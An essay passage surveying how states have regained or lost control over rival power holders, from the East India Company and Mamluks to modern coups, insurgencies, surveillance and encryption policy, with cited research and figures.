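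### Parliament takes it back

Srivastava read the records of 16,740 meetings of the East India Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. She found that after the conquest of Bengal, the Company increasingly claimed its authority as its own right rather than a privilege granted by the Crown. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company had 50,000 soldiers and was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain together.

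Parliament gained control of the East India Company when the Company ran out of money. In 1767 the Company had agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year to keep its claim to Bengal's revenue. Within a few years, war, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to smugglers left it unable to pay, and it asked for a loan. In return, Parliament passed an act in 1773 that created a governor-general to oversee the Company's Indian territories. The directors protested that they would rather do without the money. Their connections in Parliament helped them keep the trade monopoly and a majority on the governor-general's council.

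Later acts went further:

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1784 | Set up six commissioners with authority over the Company's rule in India, and forbade wars of conquest |
| 1813 | Ended the monopoly on most trade with India and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories |
| 1833 | Ended the Company's trading altogether, leaving it as an administrator |
| 1858 | Transferred the government of India to the Crown, after a rebellion that began among the Company's own Indian soldiers |

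Parliament won because it had power over the Company's charter, directors, shareholders and lenders. But its orders had less effect in India. A letter and its reply took about ten months, long enough for an official to start and finish a war. The governor-general Warren Hastings kept intervening in Indian conflicts despite instructions to stay out, and conquests continued for decades after the act of 1784. The House of Commons impeached Hastings, but the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

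Singh and Reuel cite the East India Company as a precedent for private firms with state-like powers. Its history can support either side of the argument over whether governments have leverage over such firms. The British government eventually absorbed the Company, but the Company had never tried to overthrow that government, and the process took 85 years from the first act regulating it to direct rule. British leverage came too late for the nawabs of Bengal and did not restore their power.

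### The Crown and the conquistadors

Spain recovered control over its conquerors much faster. Restall describes the conquistadors as free agents whom later writers portrayed as royal soldiers. They could take gold by force, but they needed royal approval for secure title to land, offices and native labour. Ships from Spain also brought them horses, iron and new settlers.

Charles V made Cortés governor of New Spain in 1522, which legalised a conquest that had begun as a mutiny. Royal treasury officials followed, and in 1526 a judge arrived to investigate Cortés and took over the governorship. Cortés went to Spain in 1528 to plead his case. The king made him a marquess with enormous estates but did not restore him as governor, and in 1535 the first viceroy arrived. Cortés complained about losing the governorship until he died in 1547, but he never rebelled.

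Peru was a harder test, because the conquerors there rebelled. In 1542 the Crown issued the New Laws, which restricted the conquerors' grants of native labour and stopped heirs from inheriting them. Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's half-brother, led a revolt, entered Lima in 1544 and killed the viceroy in battle in 1546. Some of his followers urged him to make himself king. He had an army, a fleet and probably the richest silver mines in the world, and Spain was months away by sea.

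Charles sent Pedro de la Gasca, a priest and lawyer, without an army but with the power to pardon rebels. The Crown also withdrew the ban on inheritance. The rebel fleet at Panama went over to Gasca, which gave him the route to Peru. Gonzalo still won a major battle in 1547, but most of his army deserted when it faced Gasca the following April. Gonzalo was executed the next day.

The government therefore regained Peru by offering the rebels much of what they had fought for. This counts as absorption, because royal officials gave the orders afterwards, but the concessions were a heavy burden that fell mostly on native Peruvians. Gonzalo's side had the same weapons as the king's men, but he could not offer his soldiers a pardon, or a title to property that would still be valid if he lost.

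### Egypt, 1250

In all of these cases, the group that overthrew a foreign government was backed by another government, which later took control of the gains. The Mamluks of Egypt had no such backing. They were slave soldiers, mostly Kipchak Turks whom traders had brought as boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea. Rulers converted them to Islam, trained them for years as mounted archers and freed them, expecting them to be loyal because they had no family or faction in the country. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought so many that one regiment, the Bahriyya, had perhaps a thousand men.

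Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a crusading army under Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, concealed his death, and the Bahriyya helped defeat the crusaders in the following months. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began replacing his father's officers with his own. In May 1250 a group of Mamluks killed him and made Shajar al-Durr sultan. Within three months the title passed to Aybak, a Mamluk commander who had married her.

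Turanshah's family, the Ayyubids, still ruled much of Syria, and one of its princes marched on Egypt to take it back. Aybak's army defeated him in 1251. The steppe peoples from whom the Mamluks came had no claim on Egypt, and no charter or foreign king had authorised the Mamluks to act. The Mamluks depended on Egypt's taxes to pay for horses, weapons and new recruits, and whoever held Cairo collected those taxes. Once they had the treasury, nobody could cut them off as Parliament could cut off the Company.

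Many Muslims still did not accept the Mamluks' right to rule. In 1261 their sultan Baybars installed a member of the Abbasid family as caliph in Cairo, three years after the Mongols had killed the last caliph in Baghdad. The new caliph had almost no power, but he could formally grant Baybars authority over Egypt and Syria. The sultanate lasted until 1517, when the Ottomans conquered it with an army that made much greater use of cannon and handguns.

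## Who has removed governments since 1945?

The Mamluks who killed Turanshah in 1250 belonged to the army that was supposed to protect him, and modern dictators have faced the same danger. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) distinguishes threats from the masses a dictator rules from threats by the elites who rule with him. He counted how dictators lost office between 1946 and 2008 and found that roughly two-thirds lost it by unconstitutional means. Of the 303 who left that way, coups removed 205 (68%), popular uprisings 11%, public pressure to democratise 10%, assassins 7% and foreign intervention 5%.

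These figures describe leaders, so they overstate how often control passed to new people. When one general replaces another, the officer corps may have as much control as before.

### Counting coups

Many researchers use a dataset that Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the head of the government, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By 2024 their list contained 491 attempts since 1950, 245 of them successful. Bolivia had 23 attempts, more than any other country. Venezuela had 13, all of which failed.

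*Leadership Transitions and Survival* points out that the definition requires an attempt to remove the leader completely. An army that leaves a president in office but dictates his policies therefore doesn't appear in the data, although the president has lost control.

The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center also includes plots that never led to an attempt. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Attempts succeeded 54% of the time, or 41% if the conspiracies count as failures. The true rate is probably lower still, since governments don't announce every plot they stop.

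Coups became more frequent again after 2020. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025) lists ten successful coups in Africa between August 2020 and November 2025, including two each in Mali and Burkina Faso. Powell and Thyne recorded an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 but had not yet coded its outcome, and they warned that coming updates would substantially revise their data.

### The guardianship dilemma

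A ruler needs an army strong enough to defeat his enemies, but an army that strong can also remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In July 2023, members of Niger's presidential guard overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum, whom they were supposed to protect, and their commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took his place. Bazoum had reportedly been planning to dismiss Tiani.

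Rulers can try to remove dangerous officers before those officers stage a coup. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who came to power in Iraq through a coup in 1968, later stripped Hardan al-Tikriti of his posts and exiled him. Al-Tikriti had helped to lead the coup and had become head of the armed forces. A year after his exile, an assassin killed him in Kuwait. But officers who expect a purge have a reason to attempt a coup before it happens. Bove and Rivera argue that co-opting elites, for example through an elected legislature, lowers the risk of a coup, while repressing them raises it. Most rulers may not need such drastic purges. Baturo and Olar (2026) measured dismissals and reshuffles in autocracies and communist politburos, and found that autocrats survive by managing their elites in more mundane ways than most accounts suggest.

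Another method is to build a second armed force to balance the army. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that these counterweights make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating one makes an attempt more likely in the following year. The counterweight can also become a danger itself, as Wagner did in Russia. Sudan's dictator Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from the army. In 2019 its leader joined the generals who overthrew Bashir, and the group has been at war with the army since April 2023.

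McMahon and Slantchev argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that the problem is less severe than it looks. Officers who overthrow a ruler also inherit his enemies. If those enemies are very dangerous, the officers might soon lose both the office and their lives, so they have good reason to stay loyal. In this model, the danger of a coup comes from disagreement about the threat. A ruler may think the enemy is frightening enough to keep his officers loyal when the officers, who may know more about it, are not frightened.

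### Why most soldiers join the side they expect to win

Coup plotters usually command only a small part of the army, and they would lose if the rest fought them. Naunihal Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014) and concluded that a coup is a coordination problem rather than a battle or a kind of election among soldiers. Most soldiers want to avoid a civil war and to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

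Suppose two of an army's ten regiments attempt a coup. If the other eight expect one another to accept it, they accept it and the coup succeeds, but the same plotters with the same weapons quickly fail if the eight expect one another to resist.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, often by seizing a broadcasting station first. Senior officers have an advantage, because they can use the normal chain of command and call meetings without arousing suspicion. But rank isn't always enough. The men who detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included his defence minister and the head of the KGB, yet their coup collapsed in three days. They had failed to silence their opponents, and on the first evening state television showed the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, defying them from the top of a tank.

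If Singh is right, giving plotters better weapons would usually make little difference, because they already use the government's weapons. A capability that changed what soldiers believed about one another would matter more, as would one that let an army operate without soldiers.

### Conquest by other states

Foreign armies used to be a much greater danger to governments. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later became states again.

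In *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, much as Lemke did later. Location mattered more. States between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared the other would take the state between them.

Fazal attributes the rarity of violent state deaths since 1945 to a norm against conquest. North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 was an exception. But the norm protects borders better than it protects governments. The Soviet Union replaced Hungary's government in 1956, and Vietnam replaced Cambodia's after invading in 1978, but neither annexed the country. Fazal does count the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as state deaths, though neither country's borders changed. In a 2025 essay that RealClearWorld carried as *Conquest Is Back*, she thought the norm was crumbling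 and warned that other powers might be tempted by conquest if Russia kept parts of Ukraine.

In "The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States" (2025), a chapter of *How States Die*, Lemke disputes the evidence for the norm against conquest. He studied only the developing world and found that unrecognised territorial groups became less likely to die after 1945, but recognised states did not. A norm among recognised states should have had the opposite effect. If his result is right, the decline that Fazal found depends on including rich countries.

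Safety from conquest may also change the guardianship dilemma. Fazal gives the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders. But a weak army was less able to defeat rebels, and in 1997 rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda drove him out.

### How civil wars end

Rebels win more often than their weakness would suggest. Fearon and Laitin (2008, *Civil war termination*) classified 119 civil wars since 1955 by whether the rebels gained what they were fighting for. Rebels who fought for control of the central government took power in one war out of four and lost more than twice as often. Lasting agreements to share power were rare.

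Their model explains why a group might fight with such poor odds. In any period, one side may win outright because a foreign ally arrives or leaves, or because the other side's supporters give up. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of winning this way each year and the rebels have a 4% chance. The war will last about seven years on average, and the rebels will win 29% of the time. If ruling is worth 1 unit a year, defeat is worth −0.2 units a year and the rebels value next year at 90% of this one, fighting is better for them than getting nothing as long as they lose less than 0.2 units a year while the war lasts.

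Compromise is difficult because of the same commitment problem that can make a government attack a growing rival. If the two sides shared power and one then seized the whole government, it would have a reason to kill or imprison the loser, who could otherwise return to war. Fearon and Laitin then read the histories of 30 randomly chosen conflicts and found that the arrival or departure of foreign support had often ended them.

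How often civil wars end in victory depends on which wars are counted. Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) covers only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Of the 113 that ended between 1940 and 2000, 70% ended in victory for one side, but only 41% of those that ended in the 1990s did. Joakim Kreutz used a threshold of 25 deaths a year in a 2015 briefing paper for the German development institute IDOS. He counted 357 endings between 1946 and 2012, of which 35% were victories and 12% were peace agreements. Another 41% had no clear outcome because fighting just fell below the threshold, sometimes with the rebels still holding territory.

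Rebel victories in Kreutz's data took about six months on average, and only nine took five years or more. Some quick ones were coup attempts, so his totals overlap with the coup lists. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (2021) also counts the fall of Romania's communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989 as a rebel victory, though many people remember it as a popular uprising.

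### Why governments began to lose to insurgents

Governments defeated insurgents much more often in the nineteenth century than they have since. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that states won about 81% of those before the end of the First World War and about 40% of those afterwards. They attributed the decline to armies' use of vehicles. Nineteenth-century soldiers moved on foot and bought food from villagers, so they learned who lived where. Mechanised armies bring their own supplies and have less contact with villagers, which makes it harder for their soldiers to tell insurgents from everyone else. They end up punishing the wrong people, some of whom then join the insurgency.

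In Lyall and Wilson's data, more mechanised armies lost more often, as did foreign occupiers and states whose opponents had outside support. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004 and found that the one with fewer vehicles collected better information and provoked less violence.

*It's All the Rage*, a reply in the journal *Small Wars & Insurgencies* (2010), disputed that mechanisation explains the outcomes. The measure, soldiers per vehicle, describes a country's whole army and not necessarily the units it sent to fight. Vehicles spread in the same decades as nationalism, mass literacy and the idea that colonies had a right to independence, and any of these could have made insurgents harder to defeat. The two American divisions served in different parts of Iraq, where the population may not have been equally hostile to begin with.

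A government can also lose an insurgency and stay in power. The Netherlands gave up Indonesia in 1949 after four years of war, but the Dutch government at home was never in danger. This is one reason a 40% success rate against insurgents is compatible with Fearon and Laitin's finding that governments usually beat rebels who want to take the capital.

In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (2010), Stathis Kalyvas and Laia Balcells studied how rebels fought in 147 civil wars between 1944 and 2004. They call a war irregular if the rebels are much weaker than the army and use guerrilla methods, and conventional if both sides have heavy weapons and front lines. In a few wars, both sides have only light weapons. During the Cold War, two-thirds of civil wars were irregular. The Soviet Union and Cuba gave rebels arms, training and money, and many supporters believed guerrillas could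 win because they had seen it happen in China and Cuba. After 1991 the share fell to about a quarter, as both superpowers stopped supplying their clients and some governments became so weak that rebels with rifles were a match for them.

In a later article, *Does Warfare Matter?* (2014), Balcells and Kalyvas found that governments tend to win irregular wars and that rebels are more likely to win conventional ones. Rebels equipped to fight an army in the open can therefore threaten a government more than rebels equipped to hide from it.

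### A billion guns

If owning weapons were enough to give people control, civilians would have it almost everywhere. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated how many firearms there were in the world at the end of 2017:

| Holder | Firearms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 857 million | 85% |
| Armed forces | 133 million | 13% |
| Police | 23 million | 2% |

These figures are rough because many countries don't register guns and many owners wouldn't admit to having one. But civilians would still own most of the world's firearms even if the estimate of civilian guns were twice the true number.

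Civilians have more than six times as many guns as armies do, but those civilians include the government's supporters and people who want a gun for hunting or to protect themselves from their neighbours. Soldiers train together, obey the same orders and receive a salary, and armies also have aircraft and armoured vehicles that the survey doesn't count. Somebody has to organise private gun owners before their guns give them power, and governments watch for attempts to do so.

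Americans own about 120 guns per 100 people and have not used them to overthrow their government. Yemenis own about 53 per 100, one of the highest rates in the world, and Houthi rebels took Yemen's capital in September 2014. But the Houthis were an organised group that had fought the government for ten years, and army units loyal to a former president helped them enter the city.

Unarmed movements have succeeded more often than armed ones. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They thought that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and make it easier for soldiers to change sides. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people may take up arms mainly against governments that ignore or shoot peaceful protesters.

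Armed groups that can't replace a government can still keep it from controlling parts of the country. Toft thought that the wide distribution of small arms, along with weak states and better insurgent strategy, had made it harder for even a well-led side to win a civil war. When neither side can win, the government keeps the capital but can't collect taxes in the hills.

### Drones

Cheap drones have let armed groups attack from the air, which used to require an air force. In 2016 and 2017 ISIS used shop-bought quadcopters to drop grenades on Iraqi soldiers in Mosul. The drones frightened the soldiers and slowed their advance, but Iraqi forces jammed many of them, began flying armed drones of their own and retook the city in July 2017.

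Myanmar is a better test, because the rebels there made large gains. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies attacked along the Chinese border, using commercial drones to bomb outposts that had been hard to storm. The rebels captured dozens of bases and, in August 2024, a regional army headquarters at Lashio. The drones helped most while only the rebels used them well, but the military government then conscripted more soldiers and bought many more drones and jammers. China pressured the rebels, who gave Lashio back in April 2025, and by the end of that year the army had retaken several other towns.

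The Houthis' drones and missiles, many based on Iranian designs, can reach targets far beyond Yemen. From November 2023 the group attacked ships in the Red Sea, and many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead. The attacks gave the Houthis leverage over distant governments but no control over anyone outside Yemen. Their power also depended partly on Iran, which supplied important components.

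### Afghanistan and Syria

Two rebel groups have recently captured national capitals after very long wars, which seems unusual judging by Kreutz's data. In 2021, the Afghan government officially had about 300,000 soldiers and police, several times as many as the Taliban, as well as an air force and artillery. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on these forces. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and Kabul on 15 August.

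American backing had been shrinking for 18 months. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, in talks that excluded the Afghan government. American air strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020. The contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft left with the troops in 2021. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction later concluded that the decision to withdraw troops and contractors was the most important cause of the army's collapse. Soldiers who had gone unpaid or run out of food saw no reason to be the last to fight, and many units surrendered in deals that village elders arranged. The army was also smaller than it looked, because corrupt commanders had been drawing pay for men who did not exist.

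In Syria, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham led an offensive from its base in the north-west on 27 November 2024. The rebels took Aleppo within days, then Hama and Homs, and entered Damascus on 8 December, as President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. Turkey supported some of the rebels. Assad had jets, tanks and helicopters, and his army had used chemical weapons earlier in the war. Russia had rescued him in 2015, but by 2024 it was busy in Ukraine. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had provided many of Assad's best fighters, and Iran did not send enough help in time. Most Syrian soldiers were poorly paid, and many took off their uniforms and went home.

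Of the factors in the Afghan government's fall, weapons mattered least. The Taliban fought with much the same rifles, mines and rockets in 2021 as in 2019, when they could not hold a single provincial capital. They got most of their modern equipment by winning, since about $7 billion worth of American-supplied equipment was still in the country when the government fell. Weapons mattered more in Syria, where HTS had spent the years since the 2020 ceasefire training its fighters and building drones, which it used to hit commanders and armoured vehicles during the offensive.

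The loss of foreign backing explains the timing in both countries, because the same armies had held on or advanced while their patrons were bombing the rebels. But it doesn't explain how quickly the armies collapsed, since an army without air support can still defend a city for months if its soldiers believe that others will fight too. Once a few cities had surrendered, each garrison had reason to expect the next to surrender as well, much as in Singh's account of coups. This collapse is hard to separate from the withdrawal of foreign support, because soldiers were partly reacting to that withdrawal.

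Foreign support doesn't reliably keep a client government in power either. Among autocracies since the Second World War, American, British and French sponsorship was not associated with longer survival. Soviet sponsorship was, apparently because Soviet advisers imposed effective methods of preventing coups.

Both governments lost control completely, so each case counts against the claim that governments can subdue a challenger in time. Neither case shows that wider access to weapons caused the loss. Ordinary citizens gained little formal control over the winners. The Taliban hold no elections and closed secondary schools to girls. In Syria, local electoral colleges rather than the public voted for members of a new assembly in October 2025, and the president was to appoint a third of the assembly.

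### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had money, scientists and chemical weapons, and it wanted to rule Japan. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first tried elections. In February 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. Asahara got fewer than 2,000 votes. The group became increasingly violent and talked of replacing the Japanese state with a theocracy under Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, more in Russia, and assets that some estimates put at close to $1 billion.

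The group tried to make biological weapons and failed, but it produced the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the group. Seven people died within days, and the police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on Tokyo underground trains heading for the district where the main ministries are, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

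Aum's leaders knew that a police raid was coming and hoped the attack would disrupt it, but the attack caused no delay. Two days later, about 2,500 officers searched the group's buildings, and in May they arrested Asahara, who was hiding in a small compartment in one of them. Trains were running again on most lines within a day. Although the group could kill commuters, it had no way to make anyone obey it afterwards, and no soldier, police unit or ministry changed sides.

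Japan's government was nonetheless slow to act. Aum members had murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son in 1989, but the police were wary of investigating a religious organisation and did not solve the case until after the attack on the Tokyo underground. A court stripped Aum of its legal status as a religious corporation in October 1995. In 1997 an independent commission refused to ban the group under the country's anti-subversion law, because it no longer seemed dangerous enough. Parliament passed a narrower law in 1999 that lets officials inspect the premises of groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder, and they still use it to watch Aum's successors.

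## Did the internet and encryption shift power away from governments?

In the 1990s, some writers expected computer networks to make governments powerless. *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty online and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, was angry about a new American law under which, he said, people could be fined $250,000 for swearing online. In 1997 the Supreme Court, part of a government whose authority online he had denied, struck down the law's ban on indecency.

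### The Sovereign Individual

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of the London *Times*, argued that the size of governments depended on how profitable violence was. They thought gunpowder had made violence most profitable on a large scale, which favoured large states over feudal lords. According to Shortform's *The Sovereign Individual Summary*, they expected nation-states to disappear because new technology would make them uneconomic and their military power irrelevant.

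Information technology was supposed to make force less profitable for governments by moving wealth out of their reach. For example, a government might spend 10 units on inspectors and police to collect 40 from a factory owner, who cannot move the factory. If the owner earned the same income from software and kept it as encrypted digital money, collecting the 40 might cost 50, and the government would do better to give up. Rich people could then choose among governments, which would have to cut taxes to keep them. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary, the conclusion was that taxation would become impossible and states would cease to exist.

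The economist Glen Weyl (2022), in *Sovereign Nonsense*, called the book rarely read but exceptionally influential in the technology world. Two other accounts, Publishers Weekly's *The Sovereign Individual* and Engelsberg Ideas' *The march of the sovereign individuals*, mention forecasts specific enough to check:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Digital commerce and currency drastically limit taxation | Taxes in the rich countries of the OECD averaged about 33% of GDP in 2000 and 34% in 2024 |
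| Citizenship becomes obsolete and new forms of sovereignty appear | The United Nations had 185 member states in 1997 and has 193 now, and people still need passports |
| By 2025 it is evident that superstates cannot work | The United States and China are intact. The European Union lost Britain but grew from 15 members to 27 |

Davidson and Rees-Mogg were right that private digital money would appear, as Bitcoin did in 2009. They were also partly right that governments would compete for mobile wealth, since the average corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in 2024. But governments made up the revenue by taxing people and purchases that could not move so easily.

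They also underestimated how much governments can achieve by using force against the holder of an asset, even when force can't reach the asset itself. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. No police force could break the encryption that protected the coins. But in 2022 American agents with a search warrant found the keys in the hacker's online storage account, seized about 94,000 of the coins, then worth $3.6 billion, and arrested him and his wife in New York.

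### How governments rule through intermediaries

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) how national governments came to regulate a global network. A government that wants to keep its citizens away from a foreign website finds a company that the site or its users depend on, such as an internet provider, a search engine or a bank. If that company has offices, staff or money in the country, the government can threaten it with fines or arrests unless it blocks the site or refuses its payments. Officials don't need to find the site's owner or punish individual users, and although some people will get around the block, most won't bother.

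Their main example is a French case against Yahoo. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the company to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law prohibits. Yahoo objected that it couldn't tell where its visitors were, but experts told the judge that internet addresses would identify about 70% of the French ones. Yahoo had a French subsidiary that the court could fine, and in January 2001 it banned such items from its auctions altogether. Movius (2007), reviewing the book, highlights its claim that the internet had changed from a technology that resists territorial law into one that helps enforce it. Websites that use software to find a visitor's country and show local advertisements can also use it to apply local laws.

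The court could not directly reach a company with no presence in France, but Goldsmith wrote that France could regulate its own users, internet providers and financial intermediaries. The United States did this with online gambling in 2006, when Congress barred gambling sites from accepting payments for illegal bets and made banks help block those payments. PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar, stopped taking American bets as soon as the law was signed. American senators later put similar pressure on the payment companies behind Libra.

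The law professor Orin Kerr counted nine examples in the book of governments regulating the internet. Because these cases were selected, they show how control works but not how often it succeeds. File sharing is a good counterexample. In Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*, Barlow admitted that courts could shut down Napster, a company that helped people copy music, but pointed out that BitTorrent had survived. The BitTorrent protocol lets users' computers exchange pieces of a file directly, so the rest of the system keeps working when a court closes one site. Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem once people have downloaded them.

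### What citizens gained

Mobile phones seem to have helped Africans protest, but only in bad economic times. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) combined maps of mobile coverage across Africa with records of protests between 1998 and 2012. During downturns, protests increased more where people had a signal. Phones made people respond more strongly to the state of the economy and to their neighbours' protests. The second effect matters because a protest is safer for each person when more people join.

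Phone companies may have built networks first in places that were already more prone to protest. To deal with this, Manacorda and Tesei used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of networks for reasons unrelated to politics. In the working-paper version of *Liberation Technology*, using lightning made the estimated effects larger, if anything. But these results don't show how often the protesters got what they wanted.

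The 3G networks that followed reduced trust in governments by letting people watch videos and browse freely on their phones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. In an average region, 39% of the population gained coverage over the period, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

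The effect appeared only where governments did not censor the internet, and was stronger where they controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G made governments more popular. This suggests that people were learning about how they were governed, although Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false news also contributed.

They also studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. The average expansion of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points, while right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing, and populists in government also lost votes. Citizens became more likely to vote out whoever was in office. This changed which politicians ran the state, but the winners took over the same police and tax offices.

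### What governments gained

The same networks let governments watch their citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China, using 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 and a database of nearly three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

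Police buy more facial recognition where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how places responded to weather that makes unrest more likely. In prefectures where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras halved the effect, but cameras alone did not reduce it. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, which suggests that the results don't simply reflect better-run local governments.

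The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise, and significant only at the 10% level in two of its four versions. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They also found that police departments hired fewer officers after buying the technology, and assigned more of their new recruits to desk jobs. A government that needs fewer officers to patrol the streets depends less on officers' willingness to obey.

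Syria's government used the internet to choose whom to kill. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argued that leaving the internet on lets a government find particular opponents, especially in areas it doesn't fully control. Cutting it off makes it harder for the opposition to organise but deprives the government of this information, so its violence becomes less targeted. In preliminary results, Gohdes (2014) found that in provinces with full internet access about one killing in four was targeted, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

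In a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book, Gohdes reports that the Syrian government timed large shutdowns to coincide with offensives. It may have cut off places it already planned to attack, so the shutdowns did not necessarily cause the indiscriminate killing. Iran's government shut down the internet for about a week in November 2019 while its forces killed protesters. Both governments could shut down the internet easily because only a few organisations connected their countries to the outside world. A 2012 estimate put 132 countries at severe or significant risk of a shutdown for similar reasons.

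So phones and 3G helped citizens most where the government didn't control what travelled over the network. But an organised army still drove Assad out of Syria in 2024, despite his government's digital surveillance.

### Why the United States gave up controlling encryption

Encryption poses the hardest challenge to the idea that governments can use leverage to keep control. It takes little computation to use, and force cannot make the math behind it easier to solve. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number while adding almost no work for the user. If a computer could try every 40-bit key in one second, it would need about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

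During the Cold War, the American government treated strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s, companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email with much longer keys, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent three years investigating him for exporting arms without a licence, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then, MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, which people could legally send abroad and type or scan into a computer.

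The Clinton administration also tried to give the public encryption that the police could undo. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could use both halves to decrypt the calls. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could send a false identifying code, so that the chip still encrypted the call but the police could not find the right key. The plan had failed by 1996. Few people had bought phones with the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone that American officials could listen to.

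The government could have banned other encryption at home, but online shopping and banking needed it, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign ones that could offer longer keys. Some judges also held that computer code was a form of speech. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the export restrictions. This was a defeat for a government that had recognised the problem early and had the world's most capable intelligence agencies, but still could not stop the technology from spreading. The government lost control of encryption, but no rival replaced the government, because encryption isn't an organisation that can give orders.

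### Getting around the encryption

Police and intelligence agencies responded to encryption by seeking information from the devices and companies at either end of a message. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency was spending about $250 million a year on a programme to make commercial products easier to spy on, partly by influencing their design. Agencies also collect records of who contacted whom and when, which message encryption doesn't usually hide.

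In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to help it unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused to write the necessary software, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with about 60,000 users, many of them criminals, and read messages on it for months. The hack had led to more than 6,500 arrests by mid-2023. The FBI also secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, Anom, whose customers thought it was protecting them from the police.

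These methods work well against chosen targets, but each takes effort and may stop working once people learn about it. A small group of plotters may therefore escape notice, while a large movement is more likely to contain an informer.

Governments were still trying to get easier access in 2026:

- **Britain:** In January 2025 the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud data, including that of users abroad. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers instead. American officials objected, and in August they said that Britain had backed down, but the press soon reported a new order limited to British users. At the start of 2026, British customers still could not turn the feature on.
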